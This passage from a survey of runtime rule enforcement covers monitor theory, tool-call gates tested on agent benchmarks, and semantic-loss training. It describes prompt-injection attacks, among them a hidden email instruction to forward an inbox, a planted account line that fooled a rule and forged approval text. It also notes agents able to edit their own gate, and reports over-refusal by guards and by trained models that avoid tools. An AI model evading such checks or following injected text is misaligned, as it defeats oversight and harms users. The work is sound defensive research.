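Holding actions back also works only if the actions can wait. Database transactions usually can, but Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email if the program needs the reply to continue. Many tool calls have the same problem. A booking call may return a reservation number that the agent needs for its next call, so the monitor would need a private copy of the booking system to produce one. Ray uses the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" to distinguish the two kinds of monitor. An edit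 automaton can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, whereas a gate must decide on the payment immediately and cannot retrieve the money afterwards.

### Events that a monitor cannot prevent

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because it cannot stop time from passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the system before the limit is exceeded, although the person waiting still does not get the resource.

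Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general theory by separating controllable events, which a monitor can prevent, from events that it can only observe. They compare two policies in a system with a ticking clock:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must be followed by a delivery within three time units.

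Both are safety properties, but a monitor can enforce only the first. Only a login can break that rule, and the monitor can refuse logins. A clock tick can break the second rule. After a request and three ticks the run still complies, but the fourth tick breaks the rule and the monitor cannot prevent it.

A halting monitor can enforce a policy if and only if three conditions hold. First, every violating run must have a beginning that no continuation can make compliant and that ends in an event the monitor can control. Second, a program must be able to decide whether any given finite run is the beginning of a compliant one. Third, the empty run must comply. When the policy is expressed as a finite automaton, software can test whether a monitor could enforce it, though the test can be slow. For automata with an unlimited stack, no program can test this in every case.

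The same distinction applies to vehicles, where the layer can only observe the car's momentum and other drivers' behaviour, so it has to look ahead.

### Giving duties a deadline or a closing condition

A halting monitor cannot enforce a duty with no deadline, such as "eventually delete this customer's data", because it is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, but as the delivery example shows, a monitor that can only halt the system still cannot ensure the duty is done. The layer must also be able to perform the duty itself.

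Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, therefore add causable events, which the enforcer can bring about, to observable events and those that can be suppressed. In their work on the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, using personal data is suppressable if the application must ask permission before each use, and erasing it is causable if the application gives the enforcer an interface for deletion. The enforcer can also send commands unprompted, so it can delete the data before the deadline even if the application does nothing. A deadline rule that is enforceable in one system may therefore be unenforceable in another that lacks the deletion interface. *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) makes the general point that what an enforcer can do determines which policies it can enforce. *Scaling Up Proactive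 Enforcement* (2025) presents EnfGuard, a tool for this kind of enforcement that its developers tested on six benchmarks with both real and synthetic policies.

A layer that cannot perform a duty itself can still respond when the agent misses the deadline. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an agent that may install software on a company's machines if it accepts a duty to notify the chief information security officer. The layer permits the installation, tells the agent about the duty, registers a deadline, and escalates if the agent misses it. The layer can therefore guarantee that a missed deadline is escalated, but it still depends on the agent to send the notification.

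The other remedy is to attach the duty to an action the layer can block. For example, the rule "read the file back eventually" becomes "do not close the task until you have read the file back". Only a call that closes the task can break the new rule, and a gate can block that call. *TraceGrant* (2026) treats an agent's task as complete only when the required obligations are closed, and He and colleagues also check for outstanding duties at completion.

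Such a check needs a list of what the agent still has to do. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes an engine that computes this list for assistants in cars. The engine uses the agent's latest observations to estimate the state of the car after the proposed actions. It then finds each window, seat or destination that would break a rule and lists the actions needed to correct it, leaving out those the agent has already performed or proposed. The agent receives the remaining actions in a form it can execute directly.

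A closing condition is weaker than the original duty. If the agent never tries to close the task, the file stays unchecked, although nobody is told that the work is finished. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* illustrates this limit with a gate placed in front of agents that had to carry out the steps of a project on request, in a permitted order. A trivial program that attempted every requested step would score perfectly behind a gate with the correct task graph, because the gate would refuse every wrong attempt. But the gate could not make an agent attempt a permitted step. A gate is therefore much more useful for an agent that does too much than for one that does too little.

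### Rules that compare runs

The first step of Schneider's argument excludes any rule that compares one run with another. Such rules are called hyperproperties, a name that *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) traces to work by Clarkson and Schneider in 2008. A standard example is noninterference, which requires that a user with low security clearance sees the same things whether or not a user with high clearance has acted.

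A monitor that observes only one run of a system cannot detect violations that depend on what the system would have done with different inputs. Suppose an office assistant with access to salary records tells a visitor that a meeting starts at three. Nothing is wrong with the answer itself, but it reveals something about the director's salary if the assistant would have said four had that salary been lower. Equal treatment of applicants has the same structure. A lender's refusal may be within its policy and still be discriminatory if the lender would have accepted the same application from a member of another group.

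A layer could keep records of earlier runs and compare them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) examines when this works. If a fixed number of runs proceed in parallel, an enforcer can compare them as they go, and the paper gives an algorithm for a large class of rules. If runs arrive one after another without limit, the problem is undecidable in general, though the paper gives an algorithm for rules with a safety character. It also notes that halting the system does not ensure privacy, because an attacker may learn something from the halt. Enforcing consistency between applicants can also repeat an injustice, because if the first applicant was unjustly refused, the layer will refuse the next identical one too.

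The usual solution is a stricter rule that applies to each run separately. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce such a rule. Forbidding all messages after the agent reads a file keeps it from sending the file's contents, but also blocks harmless messages. For applicants, the layer could compute each decision with a fixed formula from permitted fields such as income and debt. Identical applications would then get identical results, but the model would have little role in the decisions, and approval rates could still differ between groups with different incomes.

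### Five requirements

| Requirement | Type of property | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer at most $500 a day to any recipient | Safety | Enforce it with a counter |
| Read a record before changing it | Safety | Enforce it with a log of earlier calls |
| Check a file after writing it | Liveness | Enforce a substitute: no closing the task before the check |
| Treat applicants equally | Hyperproperty | Enforce a stricter rule for each decision |
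| Give truthful answers | Safety, but with a predicate that is often undecidable | Check only statements that it can compare with trusted data |

For the spending limit, Ray keeps one counter for each recipient and day. If the agent has already sent someone $430 today, the gate refuses a further $100 but allows $70. A trusted clock must supply the date. Because these counters only go up, software can analyse the rules in advance. Ray proves that if rules can use two counters that also go down and can be tested for zero, no program can always decide whether the rules would ever block anything.

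To enforce a rule that the model must read a record before changing it, the gate searches its log for a successful read of that record. This check can confirm that the read happened, but not that the model used the result.

Instead of relying on the closing condition for the file, a layer with access to the files could read each one back after every write and compare its contents with what the agent meant to save, since reading is normally harmless.

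Truthfulness is a safety property, because nothing sent later can undo a false answer. The difficulty is testing whether a statement is true. A gate can check "your flight leaves at 9:40" against the timetable, but it has no data for checking "you will like this hotel". Developers can ask another model to judge such statements, but this gives them at best a statistical bound on the error rate.

Even a statistical bound on missed attacks can require blocking many ordinary requests. In a related task, Ray had 23 models distinguish 35 instructions from attackers from 97 ordinary requests, and set each model's threshold so that it should miss no more than a chosen share of the attacks. With a limit of 5%, every model had to block everything. This was probably due more to the small sample than to the quality of the models, since each calibration used only half of the attacks and the standard method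 needs at least 19 examples for a 5% limit. With a limit of 10%, one model missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests.

### The conditions for a guarantee

Even a rule of the right type is enforceable only if every relevant action passes through the layer. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and a rule about sending must cover them all. This is especially hard when an agent has a general command-line tool. *Tether* (2026) discusses a rule against uploading any copy of a confidential file unless the agent has since rewritten it. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can refer to those operations directly. If it has only a command line, each event is a string of text, and the rule can only approximate its purpose because countless commands can copy a file. *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*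 (Hublet, Basin and colleagues, 2025) makes developers responsible for ensuring that low-level actions report the right high-level events.

The model must also be unable to alter the layer. An agent that can edit the gate's configuration file or reset its spending counter is not bound by the gate. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) assumes that malware has already taken over the industrial controller. The enforcer, a type of edit automaton, therefore runs on separate hardware with no internet or USB connection, and nobody can reconfigure it while it runs. It suppresses incorrect commands and issues correct ones. Engineers can still upgrade the controller, because the enforcer's rules depend on the physics of the plant and not on the controller's code. The paper tests the design on a simulated water-treatment system with five different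 pieces of malware.

The third condition is that the layer can decide every predicate from information it has and can trust. A complete log may still be untrustworthy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that rules that use context from earlier events depend on content that an attacker may be able to write. If a gate requires approval before a risky action and accepts text from an email as proof, an attacker can satisfy the rule by sending that email.

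Finally, the layer needs a safe fallback. Ray shows that blocking always works for a safety property over an agent's own actions, because a blocked call adds nothing to the record of what the agent has done and so can't complete a violation. This result does not extend to moving vehicles or to duties with deadlines. If the gate blocks a transfer because of the $500 limit, it enforces the limit but may cause the user to miss a rent payment due that day.

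## How well do rule layers work on language-model agents?

A language-model agent is in some ways easier to guard than a car, because a program can read the names and arguments of its tool calls, and a blocked call usually changes nothing. As in the cancellation example, a gate looks up the facts needed to apply its rule, then either passes the call on or blocks it and gives a reason.

The look-up helps when a customer lies. In one task of the airline benchmark, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues report that agents with gates handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without gates did so at most once in 16. The gate took the booking time from the database, so the customer's false time had no effect.

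*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) treats approvals in the same way. Its gate accepts a customer's confirmation only once, and only for the exact action and arguments the customer saw. Text in a tool's output saying that the customer has already agreed does not count as confirmation. The gate also blocks a call if the data it needs is missing or malformed, whereas Reddy and colleagues' gates let a call through when the gate itself crashes.

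Checking the facts before acting leaves a gap in which they can change. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested 16 infrastructure operations, such as promoting a data snapshot. When they timed another program's change to fall in this gap, a check followed by a separate write led to unsafe changes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. The database can close the gap by testing the condition in the same statement that makes the change. The choice of condition also matters. A guard that refused whenever the record's version number had changed blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe, for instance when someone had only added an audit note. A guard that tested the safety condition itself blocked none of them, though it missed all five hazards that its condition did not cover.

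### Text filters and model judges

A text filter screens what the model writes to the user. It might catch an abusive reply, but it can't tell a forbidden cancellation call from a permitted one, because only the booking record distinguishes them.

Formal rules are not always enforced deterministically. In NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from Nvidia, developers write permitted conversation flows in a formal language called Colang. According to *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), the toolkit selects the relevant policy by comparing numerical representations of the text and enforces it by prompting a model. Both steps can fail in ways that developers cannot see by reading the rule.

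Some studies use an even simpler form of the toolkit as a baseline. In *AgentTrust* (2026), the NeMo baseline is a prompt that asks a model whether a proposed action is safe. It wrongly blocked 96.2% of safe actions, including routine commands such as "git status". This result comes from one prompt and one model, so it is weak evidence about the toolkit as a whole. DeepSeek-V3 with a different short prompt gave the right verdict 82.3% of the time, compared with 95.0% for AgentTrust's own rule-based system.

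A model judge can also do better than a guard that works from an editable tree of policies. In *Jev-Guard* (2026), the agent completed 57 of 64 ordinary tasks with the judge and 51 with the policy tree, although the judge took 4.8 seconds to review each task and the tree took 1.3. No attack succeeded against either guard, but none succeeded against the unguarded agent either, so the experiment does not show which guard protects better.

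In a more controlled comparison, Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, gave the same structured facts about tools and tasks to logic rules, hand-written Python checks and a language model, gpt-oss-120b. All three decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. The researchers had designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so a perfect score mainly shows that each version implemented the policy as intended. When they removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt but left the facts, its accuracy fell to 75%.

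A second test compared the three versions on deciding which tools to admit. They tied when they had evidence from test runs. Once the researchers added an analysis of the tools' source code, the Python checks rejected five of eight harmless tools, while the logic rules and the model each rejected two. A model can therefore apply a written policy well if someone has already established the facts. However, it uses about 3,300 tokens per decision at run time and is not guaranteed to decide the same case the same way twice.

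### The airline experiment

The most detailed test of simple gates is Reddy and colleagues' *Reason Less, Verify More*. With gpt-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of the failures they observed were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error. They added four gates, which checked cancellations, baggage changes, passenger counts, and whether the agent had read a record before changing it. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks that succeeded on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. A second experiment with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain in success rate, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

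Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

The researchers also audited five candidate gates, including one for basic-economy tickets that they left out of the final four. They counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution did not make the call either.

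| Gate | Refusals | Correct | Change in success when removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement. This is plausible because the gate refused the most calls and was never wrong, but the last column is weak evidence for their conclusion. Removing the passenger-count gate, which was also never wrong, appeared to raise success by 4 points, so differences of this size are probably noise.

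The gain also depends on the tools not enforcing the policy themselves. In the benchmark's retail domain, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls, success went from 62.5% to 57.8% over 64 attempts when gates were added. The difference is within chance, and much of it came from a faulty gate that refused corrected retries. A developer who controls the tool can put the check inside it instead of adding a gate. The gain also varies with the mix of tasks, and was 30 points on eight airline tasks that the researchers had selected for this kind of failure.

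With gpt-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and the researchers did not replicate the result. In 43 of 250 attempts, the newer model still proposed calls that the gates refused. Three tasks in which the gates intervened went worse than before.

An agent may not find another way to complete a task after a refusal. On one task, the gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which failed all five times. The experiment also does not show how much of the gain came from the blocking and how much from the explanation that the model received. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well, and they tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for.

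### Rule languages

Reddy and colleagues wrote each gate as a small program. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and an action to enforce. One example rule is triggered by a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and if so asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have the model re-examine its plan. The last option makes the response probabilistic, even though the trigger and check are exact.

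The researchers tested the language in three areas. For agents that write and run code, they used 25 types of risky instruction. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333. Of the rest, 58 did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless. They wrote the code rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so these results show that the language can express such rules but not how the rules would cope with new risks. For simulated household robots, the rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories, but the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios that normally led to violations, the vehicle obeyed the law every time when the rules were in place. Evaluating the rules' conditions took under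 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average coding task.

A fixed set of rules suits a general assistant poorly, because sending an email may be the purpose of one task and a sign of an attack in another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write a policy for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email, and the list says to summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The policy permits reading 20 messages and posting to that one account, and blocks everything else. If one of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection, the agent may try to follow it, but the policy blocks the call because no rule permits it.

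The policy has to change as the agent learns what the task involves, and an attacker could exploit those changes. Before each update, a logic solver checks whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one did not. If it would, the update needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. In the tests, only 6% of updates permitted new calls.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the system approved every expansion automatically, so these results measure how well the model wrote its policies, without the protection that approval is meant to provide. When a person reviewed the initial policy and the expansions on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Most of the remaining failures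 on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

### Harm spread over several calls

A gate that examines only the current call must make the same decision every time that call appears in the same state, even when earlier calls determine whether it is harmful. For example, updating a project on GitHub is usually harmless, but it can leak data if the agent has just queried a private database. A gate with no record of the query must either allow the update in both cases or refuse it in both. In one experiment, Ravindran and Deochake removed the rules about combinations of calls from their Python checks. The checks still decided all 12 single-call scenarios correctly, but they allowed forbidden workflows in four of the eight multi-step scenarios.

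Tracking earlier calls helps only if the record contains the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applies five general rules, only to recorded agent runs. Each rule requires approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion. On AgentDojo recordings of GPT-4o, the rules fired in 70.1% of successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of harmless runs (36 of 123). They also flagged the final harmful step in 71.8% of 483 attacks from STAC, a collection of attacks that cause harm through a series of calls that each look harmless.

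The false-alarm rate is high because AgentDojo users give one instruction and never speak again, so the recordings contain no approvals. A rule that payments need approval therefore flags every payment. On the banking tasks, at least one rule fired in 79.2% of harmless runs. In 52.5% of the recorded customer-service runs from τ-bench, the user gave approval before the agent changed anything, so the same rules would have approvals to check.

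A more specific rule works better even on AgentDojo. It flags a payment only if the recipient has not appeared earlier in the account data. On the banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 in 25 harmless runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. When the researchers planted a single line that looked like an account entry, the rule missed 94% of the payments it had previously flagged. They closed this loophole by trusting a recipient only if the name or account number came back from a look-up the agent itself made. This did not change the number of attacks detected. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the look-up could still defeat the rule.

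These results come from recordings, and a live agent might react to a refusal by trying something else. They still give some idea of when rules fire. In 52.4% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. A working gate would have had a chance to stop the attacks in both groups.

### The cost of enforcing rules strictly

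LeanGuard combines memory with strict defaults. Its policies can require that a condition was true at the previous relevant step, was true at least once, or has stayed true since an earlier event. The developers write the policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and prove that the program's decision always matches the policy's formal meaning.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-Bench. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. With it they carried out none, but this was guaranteed by the design, because the gate blocked calls using the same policy that defined violations. As a separate check, a language model looked for breaches of the original written policy. The gate reduced the share of runs flagged from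 9.7% to 6.5%, though some of the flags were mistakes. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into gates, counts violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so its results don't depend on the gates' own definition of a violation.

The gate modestly lowered the success rate on these tasks, from 72.7% without it to 68.9% when it refused calls without giving a reason. When the gate named the broken rule and added a hint, the success rate was 70.9%, which is not clearly different from either figure. These explanations raised the share of refused actions that an agent later carried out properly from 5.5% to 9.1%, and made repeated attempts less common. Even so, agents never completed most of the refused actions, many of which they should not have attempted at all.

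The gate interfered with ordinary tasks much more on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, and of attacks hidden in content that the agent reads from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything, so success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The gate protected agents without this loss only on the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes. There, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, and success on ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%.

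A gate on tool calls cannot stop an agent from causing harm through what it says. In customer-service and travel tasks on DTap, attacks aimed at this kind of harm succeeded in 41.0% of runs without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

### Will better models make gates unnecessary?

Most of these experiments used models that are now old or small.

| Work | Agents tested | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5.2 | July 2024, December 2025 |
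| Shi and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4o, also Claude Sonnet 4 and others | May 2024, May 2025 |
| *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | Mainly recordings of GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Sankar and colleagues | Qwen3.5 (0.8 to 9 billion parameters), Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 2026 |

None of these agents is among the strongest of late 2026. The gate's guarantee also holds for stronger models, because a gate blocks a forbidden call whichever model proposes it. But those models may differ in how often they propose forbidden calls and how well they recover when one is blocked, so the gate may improve their results by a different amount.

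There is some evidence that agents need rule layers less than they used to. Without any defence, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o but only 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4. Progent reduced the Claude Sonnet 4 rate to 0.5%. In the Jev-Guard experiment, the unguarded agent committed no violations.

More capable models are not always safer. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the success rate of direct attacks on DTap rose with model size, from 46.7% for the smallest to 74.4% for the largest, probably because the larger models were better at carrying out the attacker's instructions. The rate was lower, at 40.3%, for the 27-billion-parameter model from the next generation.

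Training a model to follow the rules has limits of its own. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) trains models on a gate's verdicts. After one form of training, attacks still succeeded in 5.2% of test runs, and switching the gate on reduced this to zero. Another form lowered the rate to 0.4% without a gate. The researchers also tested this second model in 41 situations where it could call a tool in a permitted or a forbidden way. It never made the forbidden call, but it made the permitted one only 24% of the time, so much of its compliance came from not using the tool.

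Some failures don't depend on a model's ability. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations without a guard, a 31-billion-parameter model made unsafe changes as often as a 4-billion-parameter one, because the relevant facts changed after the models had read them. A check at the moment of writing can detect that the facts have changed, which a model cannot discover by reasoning alone.

The best argument for removing gates as models improve is that a growing share of the gates' refusals can be mistakes. Suppose a gate catches every forbidden call and wrongly refuses 1% of permitted ones. If an agent makes 1,000 calls and 100 are forbidden, the gate refuses those 100 and 9 permitted calls. If a better model makes only one forbidden call in 1,000, the gate refuses that one and about 10 permitted calls. A gate like the one for baggage, which was wrong 95% of the time even with a weak model, would do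 more harm than good with a strong one. The cancellation gate made no mistakes in 161 refusals and takes almost no time to run. An airline that handles a million cancellation calls would have good reason to keep it even if only one call in 1,000 were forbidden, because without the gate 1,000 bookings would be wrongly cancelled.

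## How can rules be built into a model's outputs?

Developers can build a rule into a model by penalizing violations during training or by changing the probabilities that the model outputs. Most research on these methods uses classifiers that answer several related yes-or-no questions at once. With these classifiers, a logical formula can state which combinations of answers the rule permits.

*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends medicines and must never combine two that are dangerous together. Suppose that for one patient a network gives drug A a probability of 0.7 and drug B 0.6, and treats the two choices as independent. The rule forbids prescribing both.

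| Prescription | Network's probability | Permitted? | Probability given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | No | 0 |
| A alone | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | Yes | 0.28 / 0.58 = 0.483 |
| B alone | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | Yes | 0.18 / 0.58 = 0.310 |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.12 / 0.58 = 0.207 |

The three permitted prescriptions have a total probability of 0.58, called the permitted mass. Conditioning on the rule means dividing each one's probability by this total, which gives the last column.

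The network's most likely answer is the forbidden one. An outside check blocks that answer, and the patient gets a fallback, such as a referral to a pharmacist.

### Semantic loss: a penalty during training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn the permitted mass into a training penalty:

semantic loss = −ln(permitted mass)

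For this patient, the semantic loss is −ln 0.58, or about 0.545. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus w times the semantic loss, where the developer chooses the weight w.

The semantic loss depends only on what a rule means, while penalties from fuzzy logic also depend on how the rule is written. In one common fuzzy logic, "p and q" has the truth value max(0, p + q − 1), and "p or q" has the value min(1, p + q). The formula "not A or not B" then scores 0.7 for this patient. A formula that joins the three permitted prescriptions with "or" scores 0.1, although it permits the same prescriptions.

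The penalty makes violations rarer but does not rule them out. If training lowered B's probability to 0.1, the permitted mass would rise to 0.93 and the semantic loss would fall to about 0.07, but a random draw would contain both drugs 7% of the time. The loss reaches zero only when one of the two probabilities is exactly zero, which the usual output function, the sigmoid, never returns. A system that always takes the most likely answer might obey the rule on all its training data, but it could break the rule for new patients.

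Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on two tasks in which most combinations of answers are invalid. In the first, a small network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. In the second, it had to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi, given that person's ranking of six others. The penalty raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9% and the share of valid rankings from 2.7% to 55.3%. The share of completely correct paths rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. Even without the penalty, the network labeled 85.9% of individual connections correctly, so its main problem was that the answers did not fit together.

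The difficulty arises partly because the network treats its answers as independent. If A alone and B alone are equally good, the obvious output is a probability of 0.5 for each drug, but independent draws would then prescribe both a quarter of the time. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a second penalty that grows when the network spreads its probability over many permitted answers, which pushes it towards a single answer. This raised the share of valid outputs to 91.6% for paths and 96.0% for rankings. On a harder task, finding the cheapest route across 12-by-12 maps from the game *Warcraft II*, the two penalties together raised it only from 56.9% to 69.8%.

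A heavy penalty can also teach a network to avoid whatever the rule is about. The same researchers trained a network to generate *Super Mario* levels, using a rule about how pipe tiles must fit together. With a large weight on the penalty, the network could satisfy the rule by generating levels without pipes, just as a medicine network could satisfy its rule by prescribing nothing. The researchers therefore introduced the penalty late and increased its weight gradually, which nearly doubled the validity of the levels and kept about 82% of the pipe tiles.

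The penalty is most useful when labelled data is scarce, because it can be computed for unlabelled examples too. Xu and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, only 100 of them labelled, and used the penalty to enforce the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. This raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images had labels, the penalty made almost no difference.

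### Semantic probabilistic layers: giving forbidden answers zero probability

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the network's last layer with one that conditions on the rule:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y is a complete set of answers, and q is the network's own distribution. The function c is 1 if the answers satisfy the rule and 0 otherwise. Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all possible answers, which is the permitted mass. For the patient, the formula gives the last column of the table above. The forbidden prescription gets probability zero whatever the network has learned, so the rule has a per-decision guarantee, even on inputs unlike any in the training data.

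The 2022 paper repeats the path and sushi tasks:

| Method | Valid paths | Completely correct paths | Valid rankings | Completely correct rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 7.0% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Semantic loss | 75.2% | 28.5% | 69.8% | 15.0% |
| Semantic loss with the second penalty | 91.6% | 30.1% | 96.0% | 18.2% |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 100% | 37.6% | 100% | 20.8% |

On the *Warcraft* maps, 56.9% of paths were valid without a rule, 61.2% with the semantic loss and 100% with the layer. The paths that matched the reference exactly made up 55.0%, 59.4% and 78.2%, respectively. The layer's perfect validity follows from its design, but its gain in accuracy is harder to attribute because it also used a more flexible distribution q, which can represent dependence between answers.

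Ahmed and colleagues also compared their layer with an older one, HMCNN, on 12 datasets in which some labels imply others, as "dog" implies "animal". Both layers obeyed these rules on every prediction. The newer layer got every label right more often on 11 datasets and about as often on the twelfth. Layers that guarantee valid outputs can therefore still differ greatly in accuracy. On one dataset, of microscopic algae, the newer layer got every label right for 58.7% of examples, compared with 48.2% for HMCNN.

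### Computing the permitted mass with circuits

Two drugs have four possible combinations, but a hundred drugs have about 10³⁰, far too many to add up one at a time. Both the semantic loss and the layer avoid this by first compiling the rule into a circuit of AND and OR gates. Multiplication then replaces each AND, and addition replaces each OR. One circuit for the two-drug rule is

(A and not B) or (not A and (B or not B))

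which becomes

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58

The same replacement in the shorter formula "not A or not B" gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is wrong because it counts the case of neither drug twice. For the total to be right, the alternatives under each OR must exclude one another, and the inputs to each AND must involve different variables. The calculation then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many combinations it covers.

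The circuit can be enormous, however. Its size grows only in proportion to n for the rule that exactly one of n labels is true, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the length of the rule. Calculating the permitted mass is #P-hard in general, so no known fast method works for every rule. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, point out that rules of bounded treewidth are manageable. These are, roughly, rules whose variables are connected in something close to a chain or a tree. A list of drugs in which each interacts only with those next to it would be easy to handle, while a dense web of interactions might not be.

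The largest circuit for the *Warcraft* maps had a size of about 10¹⁰, even though the researchers limited the rule to paths of fewer than 29 steps. They did not report the layer's running time. Konathala and colleagues later timed it on a task in which a network reads several handwritten digits and predicts their sum, with a rule that the digits and the sum must agree. One pass through the training data took 4.1 seconds with two digits, but with 16 digits the layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example.

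### Redrawing until a check passes

A rule layer can produce exactly the same probabilities without any circuit. Suppose that a system draws a prescription from the network, checks it, and draws again if it contains both drugs. It can arrive at A alone on the first draw, or on the second after one rejection, or on the third after two:

0.28 + 0.42 × 0.28 + 0.42² × 0.28 + … = 0.28 / (1 − 0.42) = 0.483

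The same sum gives 0.310 for B alone and 0.207 for neither, so the results match the last column of the table. For a fixed network and a correct check, the two methods are equally safe.

The match holds only if the system discards the whole prescription and draws at random. If it kept drug A and redrew only the decision about B, A alone would have a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.483. If it always took the most likely answer, it would propose both drugs every time. Such a system could instead go down the network's ranking, as Alshiekh and colleagues' post-posed shield does. It would then choose A alone, which is also the most likely answer after conditioning.

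Redrawing takes few draws when the network gives permitted answers a high total probability. For this patient that probability is 0.58, so it takes 1/0.58, or about 1.7, draws on average. If the probability were one in a million, it would take a million draws on average. A real system would limit the number of draws. With a limit of three, it would still have no answer for this patient 0.42³ = 7.4% of the time and would need a fallback. Conditioning always returns an answer as long as the rule permits at least one.

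A layer that always gives an answer can also hide a problem. Suppose the network gives each drug a probability of 0.99. The permitted mass is then only 0.02, and conditioning gives about 0.4975 to A alone and the same to B alone. The layer would choose between the drugs almost at random, although the network had strongly favoured prescribing both. An outside check would block the prescription and could alert someone. A system that conditions could do the same by referring every case with a low permitted mass to a person, since the layer already calculates that mass.

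### Training through the rule

Conditioning can also be part of training, which an outside check cannot. Ledaguenel and colleagues set out the loss for each method, and the formulas show that the penalty and the layer affect training in opposite ways. If the correct prescription in the training data is A alone, the losses are

- ordinary training: −ln 0.28 = 1.273
- semantic loss with w = 1: 1.273 + 0.545 = 1.818
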